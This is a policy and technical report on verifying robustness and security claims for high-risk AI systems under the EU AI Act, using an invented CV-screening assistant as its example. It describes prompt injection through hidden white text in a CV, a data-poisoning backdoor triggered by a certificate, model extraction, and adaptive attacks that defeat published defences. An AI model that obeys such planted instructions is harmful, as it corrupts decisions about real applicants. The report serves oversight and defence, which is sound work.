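# How regulators can verify robustness and security claims for high-risk AI systems, and whether open weights matter

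## What the law requires and what has to be checked

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are. It bans a few practices, places few requirements on most systems, and reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Among other things, these systems must withstand faults and attacks. The Act specifies who must check this before a system goes on sale, but gives much less detail about what evidence the checker should accept.

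An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or education. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

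The provider, or vendor, of a system is the company that develops it and places it on the market. Under Article 13, the provider must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested the system for and that customers can expect. In practice this should produce a robustness claim, which is a statement that a named version of the system behaves as specified under stated conditions, to a stated standard.

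### An invented system and three attacks on it

Suppose a company sells a CV-screening assistant. It started with another firm's general-purpose language model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on several years of past hiring decisions. Customers use the assistant through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. An employer's recruitment software sends each applicant's documents, and the assistant returns a short summary and a score. The model's output depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored on the company's servers where customers can't see them.

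Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, to make it act against its user or operator. For example, an applicant can add an instruction to their CV to rate them as outstanding, typed in white letters on a white background. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the hidden instruction with the rest of the text and may follow it.

Data poisoning happens months earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Someone who can add or edit records in the archive of hiring decisions, perhaps a contractor who cleans them, adds a batch of invented candidates who all mention the same obscure certificate and all got the job. The result can be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The backdoor is hard to notice because the assistant works normally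 on every CV that doesn't mention the certificate.

The third attack is model extraction, which means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The attacker needs only a customer account. A competitor could submit many CVs, record the scores, and train its own model on the paired CVs and scores. Breaking into the provider's servers to steal the weight files is a different attack and calls for conventional security defences.

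### Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the single article that requires systems to withstand all this. Under the article's first paragraph, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and must perform "consistently" on all three counts over their whole lifecycle. Paragraphs 4 and 5 address different causes of failure separately.

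Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interactions with people and other systems. Suggested measures include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. For the CV assistant, paragraph 4 covers problems such as a badly scanned page or a two-column layout that the software reads straight across.

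Paragraph 5 is about attackers. High-risk systems must hold up against outsiders who try, without authorisation, to change a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its weaknesses. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

- data poisoning, or manipulation of the training data set
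- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both errors and attacks, and call the latter "adversarial robustness". The Act treats resistance to attacks as part of cybersecurity. A provider could therefore present a sound robustness report that covers paragraph 4 but contains nothing about CVs written to manipulate the system.

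Of the three attacks on the assistant, paragraph 5 names only data poisoning, or model poisoning if the tampering happened in the base model that the provider took from the other firm. It doesn't name prompt injection, but its general opening sentence covers it, because the applicant has altered the system's output by exploiting a weakness. The closest named class is adversarial examples. The fit is slightly awkward, since a model that follows a hidden instruction is doing what its developers trained it to do. Arguably the fault lies in the surrounding system, which passed along a stranger's text without marking it as untrusted.

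Article 15 does not name model extraction either, and the case that it covers this attack is weaker. A competitor who copies the assistant does not change its use, outputs or performance, so the general sentence does not obviously apply. Coverage therefore depends on the term "confidentiality attacks", which the Act does not define.

A draft standard would fill both gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, comes from the two European standards bodies that the Commission asked to work on the Act. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in data that the system later processes, as in the white-on-white CV. The draft also counts model extraction as a confidentiality attack. But its definition of data poisoning is broader than the Act's, because it includes data that a system uses or retrieves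 while running. A doctored document in a database that the assistant consults could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so anyone comparing two vendors' figures would have to ask how each vendor classified such attacks.

### What the wording leaves open

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) provides the fullest legal reading of these paragraphs and compares the text of the Act with the machine-learning literature. Several of the problems it identifies directly affect verification.

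Article 15 does not specify how much protection is enough. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, which suggests that a provider can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable for the system's purpose. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which has no natural stopping point because a provider can nearly always add another backup or another round of testing. Neither phrase comes with a number. If hidden instructions succeed against the CV assistant once in every two hundred attempts, Article 15 does not settle whether it passes. Article 8 helps a little by requiring providers to take account of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but the state of the art in this field changes quickly.

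Nolte and colleagues also ask how a duty on the system relates to the model inside it. Article 15 binds the system, but much of the research and many of the available tests concern models. The CV assistant consists of a model, a document reader, a fixed set of instructions, some filters and a scoring rule. A filter that strips out invisible text might protect the system even if the model would follow any instruction it received. The system can also be vulnerable despite a fairly resistant model, if the document reader passes the model text in a form nobody tested. Even a good test report from the firm that made the base model therefore does not transfer to the assistant.

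The list also includes "model flaws", which the Act does not define. The other four items are things attackers do, while a flaw is a property of the model. The term could be read broadly to cover any defect, in which case no provider could show that it had dealt with the item, or narrowly, in which case it may add nothing to the rest of the list.

"Consistently" and "lifecycle" have the same problem. A language model can give the same CV two different scores on two runs, and it is unclear whether that alone counts as inconsistent performance or whether the word refers to decline over months. How long the lifecycle lasts matters because attackers keep inventing techniques after the system is sold. A system that withstood every known attack when it was assessed may fail a year later, even if its weights have not changed.

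Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually supply some of the missing numbers. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity, the heading under which all three attacks fall.

### Who does the checking

The EU's procedure for showing, before sale, that a product meets the law is the conformity assessment. The Act provides two main routes.

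Under internal control, the provider assesses conformity alone. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Under the other route, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised in the EU to assess conformity, audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and can run tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it.

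Article 43 assigns most Annex III systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system. The CV assistant will therefore reach the market without any outside body having examined the evidence that it resists attack, and its provider has no duty to commission such an examination. Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise they must have a notified body assess the system.

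Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law, so a notified body will usually assess an AI system in a medical device of moderate or high risk, because medical-device law requires it. But a high-risk AI system inside a product does not by itself trigger third-party assessment, according to the recitals of the 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Where the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so. The recitals also allow notified bodies already authorised under the product laws to assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends about six months before the duties for those products begin.

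Either way, the assessment applies to a particular version of the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a provider that retrains its assistant on another year of hiring decisions will have to work out whether that change is substantial. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate the system and, in some circumstances, get access to its source code.

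### Harmonised standards in late 2026

Because the law's wording is so open, most of the practical content has to come from standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, to write them. A standard becomes harmonised once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that conform to it then have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method must show that the method satisfies the law. If a provider has followed the standard and an authority still doubts its compliance, the authority must find the grounds itself. A vague standard could therefore be worse for verification than no standard, because it would give legal protection to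 systems that nobody had tested rigorously.

Work on the standards has run very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and the committees missed both that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the enquiry, the round of comments from national members and stakeholders (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard, so the first version may be published with known objections unanswered.

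The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including the CV assistant, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed those for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act has one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Official Journal published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider could conform fully to the standard and still sell an assistant that follows every instruction hidden in a CV. According to the European Parliament, the other standards were still in development in late October.

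The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along than the other standard that matters for Article 15. Its draft dates from May 2026, and the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July as the end of the enquiry. Encouragingly, the draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, on red-teaming (having testers play the attacker), on what the tester assumes the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. But it also lets a provider substitute other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided that the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also state in the introduction that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", so even full conformity would be better evidence of proportionate effort than of a secure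 system.

Work on a standard for robustness in the paragraph 4 sense is further behind. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, written to help providers until the harmonised standards arrive, still referred to a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18229-2 as covering transparency and did not include robustness among the major projects. Robustness now has its own part, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026, just under sixteen months before the first duties apply.

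Even a standard delivered on time might not settle much. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. The planned standards are horizontal, meaning that one text covers every sector, and they do not yet offer technical options at that level of detail. The paper's argument seems right for the CV assistant, because a useful test would specify hidden text, odd file formats and stuffed keywords, which would reveal little about a system that reads X-rays.

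Who writes these choices into the standards has also become an issue. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness from the bodies that draft the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation describe a second way to satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the Article 15 requirements, so far as its declaration of conformity under that law covers them. This probably does little for the CV assistant, because a service sold purely through an API may well fall outside that law.

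### A regime that already reviews such evidence

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines security evidence for medical devices before they reach the market. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale and an inventory of the software components. In its guidance on premarket submissions, the FDA also recommends a threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and can spend, and penetration test reports that state how independent the testers were, how long they worked and what they found. In draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the agency added data poisoning, model evasion and model theft to the threats that makers should consider. FDA reviewers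 therefore see security evidence before sale that the maker of a CV screener in Europe doesn't have to show anyone outside the company. They still work mainly from tests that the device maker ran or paid for.

### Levels of access

What a reviewer can establish also depends on their access. Black-box access, which the CV assistant's customers have, only allows querying the model. Grey-box access adds a view of some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind a score. White-box access allows a reviewer to see and use all the internals, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents, logs and staff rather than the model itself. A reviewer can have plenty of one kind of access and none of another, so someone could read the assistant's entire technical file without ever having sent it a CV.

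## When a test result supports a robustness claim

Suppose the CV assistant's instructions for use contain the claim "our CV screener is secure against manipulation". Nobody can test this claim because it doesn't specify which version of the product it covers, who might try to manipulate it, or how much a score has to change for manipulation to count as successful. If a tester raises a score by two points, they can call the claim false and the provider can reply that the change is noise.

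### The parts of a checkable claim

A claim that someone can check has six parts: the system version, the permitted attacker, the attacker's budget, the behaviour to be preserved, the metric and the pass mark. The permitted attacker and the budget together make up the threat model. For instructions hidden in CVs, the provider could write:

| Part | Statement for the CV assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 3.2, including its document reader, filters, fixed instructions and scoring rule |
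| Permitted attacker | An applicant who controls the text and format of one CV, but cannot see the weights, the filters or the fixed instructions |
| Attacker's budget | 100 versions of the CV, with a customer account that returns a score for each |
| Behaviour to be preserved | The score stays within 5 points (out of 100) of the score for the same CV without the planted text, and the assistant still ranks honest CVs accurately |
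| Metric | Attack success rate: the share of attempts that push the score beyond that margin |
| Pass mark | Below 1% of attempts, with 95% confidence |

The line about honest CVs matters because a defence can block attacks and also make the system worse at its job. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for AI agents, models that act through tools such as email and web search. On one benchmark, the PromptGuard 2 filter cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked tasks that the agent still completed fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. A CV screener could likewise reach an attack success rate of zero by rejecting every file with unusual formatting, but it would also reject many honest applicants.

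Dhouib and colleagues also state their threat model unusually clearly. Their attacker can insert text into a tool's output, but cannot change the user's request or the model's weights, or see the model's internal probabilities. When an attack aims to make the agent use a particular tool, the researchers make sure the agent has that tool, so that no attack fails merely because it was impossible. In the CV example, if a tester hid text in a part of the file that the document reader never opens, the attack would fail every time and the tester would learn nothing about the model.

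The claim in the table covers only prompt injection. Data poisoning and model extraction each need a separate claim with a different attacker. For data poisoning, the attacker might be the contractor who cleans the hiring archive.

### What auditors say they need

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what any robustness audit should include. They derived 43 requirements from 74 papers, selected from 2,890 search results, and then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement, and the respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement.

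Several of the requirements follow from the idea of a specific claim. An audit should define the claim and the boundary of the system, and state which conditions it leaves out and why. It should record what the auditor could and could not inspect, and how those limits narrow the conclusion. It should be repeated when the model, the data or the known attacks change enough to matter. The 44th requirement concerns components from other companies. The CV assistant's provider took its base model from another firm and may know little about how that firm trained it, so an auditor would have to explain how much this gap weakens the result.

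The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only about 8% of the people invited replied. The questions were also easy to agree with. For example, 87.5% of respondents thought that auditors should check the quality of their data. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. Nor has anyone tested whether two auditors who follow them would reach the same conclusion about the same system. The list is a sensible guide to what an audit report should contain, but there is no evidence yet that auditors who follow it catch more insecure systems.

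### Why a failed attack proves so little

If a provider claims that no permitted attacker can manipulate the assistant, one successful attack refutes the claim. If the provider claims only that at most 1% of attacks succeed, one success in a thousand attempts is consistent with the claim. But the claim won't hold for long if that attack is repeatable, because applicants can share a sentence that works every time, whatever the average success rate was in the test.

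Failed attacks support the claim only for the kinds of attack the tester tried. Many tests are static, meaning the tester runs a fixed list of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. A real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, revising it to get around the defence. For example, a filter that catches only white text will pass a static test made up of white text, but an applicant could get past it with a one-point font.

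An adaptive attack can also fail because the tester ran it badly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured this with one automated attack on a chat model behind a filter. The attack succeeded 88% of the time when it targeted the model and filter together, but 8% of the time when it targeted the model alone. An auditor who ran only the weaker version would have reported that the system resisted 92% of attacks. Defences that randomly alter the input are even harder to judge, because the randomness disrupts the attacker's search without necessarily removing the weakness. Against such defences, the same attack left apparent robustness above 60% in a setting where Chen and colleagues expected the true figure to be quite low.

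In static tests, a defence developed by Dhouib and colleagues cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried an adaptive attack that learns from the target model's responses. In most configurations, no attempt earned any reward, so the attack had nothing to learn from. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to static attacks.

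An auditor can partly guard against mistaking a broken test for robustness by running the same attack on a version of the system with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, the test was probably broken. If it succeeds there but fails against the defended version, the result is some evidence that the defences work, though only against that attack.

### How much a clean run of trials shows

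If a tester makes *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the probability that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for any reasonably large *n*. So 300 attempts with no successes give an upper bound of about 1%, just enough to meet the pass mark in the table, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

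Attackers rarely stop after one try, though. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 39%. The tries can come from different people. If 100 applicants to the same employer each plant one hidden instruction, there is the same 39% chance that at least one of them gets an inflated score.

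The claim above therefore contains a mistake. It allows the attacker 100 versions of the CV but sets the pass mark per attempt. If a system only just passes, with a 1% attack success rate per attempt, an attacker who tries all 100 versions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and showing that would take roughly 5,800 trials without a successful attack.

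Both formulas assume that trials are random and independent, but an attacker's tries are neither. Random trials would be a fair sample of the attacks the system will face after sale, whereas an attacker looks for the one that works. A test set of 300 CVs with slightly different wordings of the same hidden sentence is closer to one trial than to 300. An attacker's tries are also not independent, because each can build on the last. When Chen and colleagues started each search from the text that had worked on the previous prompt, their attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 36% when each search started afresh.

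The formula overstates the risk if an applicant resubmits an identical file to a system that always gives it the same score, because every try after the first has the same result. It probably understates the risk if the applicant studies each score and adjusts the wording before trying again.

A better pass mark would be that fewer than 5% of attackers succeed within their full budget of 100 tries. Each tester's whole campaign would then count as one test, and the tester could learn from every failure along the way. If 60 testers worked separately and none succeeded, the same 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 5%. Their campaigns would be much closer to independent than 60 attempts by one person. But the result would still depend on the skill of those 60 people, and a more capable attacker could later succeed.

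### Proofs for image classifiers

Unlike more trials, a proof can remove that last uncertainty, though only within narrow limits. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size will alter the system's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact guarantee for a method that works on neural networks of any size.

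Randomised smoothing takes an image, makes many copies, adds random noise to the pixels of each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. An attacker's small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Because the old and new clouds overlap so much, the vote can't change by more than a calculable amount. The certified radius, the size of change that provably leaves the winner in place, is

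*R* = (*s*/2) × (Z(*pA*) − Z(*pB*))

Here *s* is the noise level, *pA* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and *pB* is the share that get the runner-up. Z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the two Z values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. At that distance, the worst possible classifier consistent with those votes would fall from a 90% majority to an even split.

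Cohen and colleagues measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by about 5 brightness levels each, out of 255, or a single pixel by about 163.

The tester has to estimate *pA* from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. These trials are random and independent because the tester generates the noise and the attacker cannot influence it.

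For software that classifies X-rays, a certificate would cover one X-ray and every alteration of it within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It would not cover the next patient's X-ray, which needs its own certificate, or a rotated or cropped image, since those edits usually change the pixels by far more than the radius. A classifier that is confidently wrong can also get a certificate, because the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same. The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, so if a provider certifies the smoothed version and sells the ordinary one, the guarantee does not cover the product it sells.

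Accuracy falls as the guarantee gets larger. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified. For the best classifier at a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

### Why text is harder

A faint change to an image does not alter its meaning, so it is reasonable to require the same answer for every nearly identical image. Text cannot be changed by such small amounts, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between "licensed" and "unlicensed". Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that the Gaussian noise used for images has no direct equivalent for tokens.

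Researchers count changed tokens instead, but the count doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning has changed. Changing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a harmless rewrite can change nearly every token. In a related criticism, *CluCERT* (2025) argues that certificates that rely on masking words are ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning.

Instead of adding noise, Cheng and colleagues hide most of the user's text at random, repeat this many times, and take a vote among the answers. They leave the system's fixed instructions intact because they assume an attacker cannot change them. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each vote uses 10 of them, and the attacker replaces three. About 27% of the votes will then include an altered token. If the attacker flips all of those votes, the original answer survives only if it led by more than about 55 percentage points before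 the attack.

The condition printed in the paper's algorithm is too lenient. In this example, it would certify any lead, even one of 51 to 49 that the attacker could easily overturn. An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore check the proof as well as the number.

Other recent certificates cover very small changes. Chen and colleagues certified safety detectors, which are models that flag harmful requests. The certificate for a detector built on GPT-4o covers an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the text. For a detector built on Llama-3-8B, the average is 6.41 tokens, but only if the attacker is confined to a block at the end. The instruction "rate this applicant as outstanding" takes at least five tokens, and an applicant can put it anywhere in the CV.

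Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extended the approach to attackers who alter text and an image together. They proved that separate certificates for the two can't simply be combined, which matters for any system that takes both as input. Their joint certificate covered about three tokens added at the end of the text. For tokens changed anywhere in the text, it covered an average of 0.33, compared with about one when they certified the text alone. They attribute these low averages to the prompts themselves, since changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the decision between safe and unsafe.

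Even these figures make certification look better than it is. The averages for added tokens come from 100 examples, selected from 400 because at least one method could certify them. The detector also counts an input as unsafe if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe, a threshold so low that false alarms are a concern. Computing the full certificate took about 500 seconds per example on a high-end chip.

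The method looks more promising for systems that process form data, such as credit scoring. Delattre and colleagues tested it with a simple linear classifier on census records that mix numbers with categories. When an attacker could change only the numbers, they could certify correct answers for over 30% of records against changes with a combined size of up to 1.9 standard deviations. When the attacker could also change two categories, they could not certify any records against numeric changes larger than 0.75 standard deviations.

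A larger radius might not even be desirable for the CV assistant. Adding "fluent in Dutch" to a CV changes only a few tokens, but for some jobs it should raise the score. The provider wants the assistant to respond to new qualifications and ignore new instructions, and counting changed tokens doesn't distinguish between the two.

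## Evidence about prompt injection

A language model processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens. When an employer submits a CV, the assistant's software joins the provider's fixed instructions, the employer's job description and the text of the CV, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the fixed instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency the model learned from examples, so nothing in the model reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the CV as an instruction.

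Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in a blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no equivalent separation, that there may never be a complete fix, and that developers should limit the damage a manipulated model can do. OpenAI also conceded that month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

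Some developers have since become much more optimistic. In summer 2026 Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the remark in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and asked for more independent confirmation. An attack that nobody can rule out may still become rare, so Wu and the British agency could both be partly right. Whether the published attack success rates show that it has become rare depends on what they measure.

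### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

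In each automated attack, a program proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended system, scored the results, and used the highest-scoring texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. In another, the attacking model was trained further, with a reward for each success. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

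Two of the simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the planted task as a step the agent had to finish before it could carry out the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against this attack, because the planted task still appears to be part of carrying it out.

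Training the model to ignore planted instructions did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Of the four filters, which are separate models that flag suspicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and PIGuard failed 71% of the time.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions, the instructions probably came from the untrusted text. The search defeated MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Keeping the design secret therefore gave some protection, but not enough for a provider to rely on.

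These rates don't mean that 95% of hidden instructions in real CVs would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score after each try. An applicant who has 100 tries and can't see the filter's output is a much weaker attacker. Filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them for that. The study does show that the near-zero figures in the original papers mostly resulted from the developers' choice of attacks.

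Automated attacks can also make a system look more secure than it is. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A provider that reports only automated testing has probably missed some working attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that compares fixed and adaptive attacks more directly. It averages the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

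The comparison isn't quite fair, though. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". Some of the rise may come from picking cases that were easier to attack.

Their explanation for the failures is more useful than the averages. Most defences check whether text looks like a known injection, and an attacker can keep rewording it until it doesn't. He et al. instead trained a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't alter. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. This is promising, but He et al. chose those attacks themselves, and many defences that Nasr et al. later broke had also been tested against attacks their developers chose.

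### A competition with 464 attackers

Public competitions avoid part of this problem because the attackers want the defence to fail. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, ran one with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

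The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The competition also required the agent's final answer to hide what had happened. This makes it more relevant to hiring than most benchmarks, because a recruiter sees only the summary and the score.

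The participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That seems too strong, because the figures also depend on the skill and patience of the people who entered. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, which suggests that the participants hadn't run out of ideas when it ended.

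The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could watch how a model responded and submit an attack for judging only when it looked promising. They submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and a testing firm could honestly report either figure.

The best result, a 0.5% attack success rate per attempt, would meet the CV assistant's first pass mark but not the improved one, because an attacker with 100 independent tries would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

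### Figures in system cards

Developers publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model and its pre-release tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain some of the most detailed figures. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and The Decoder reports those for Claude Opus 5 and related models, from July.

| Model | Test | Tries | Safeguards | Success rate |
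|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not stated | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
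| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | Off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | On | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | Browser agent | Not stated | Off | 0.93% |

Results for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%. A provider that built the CV assistant on this model could truthfully quote the 0% figure, but it would be little evidence of how the assistant handles scanned documents. The browser results also show that a newer or larger model isn't always safer. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against the cheaper Sonnet 5.

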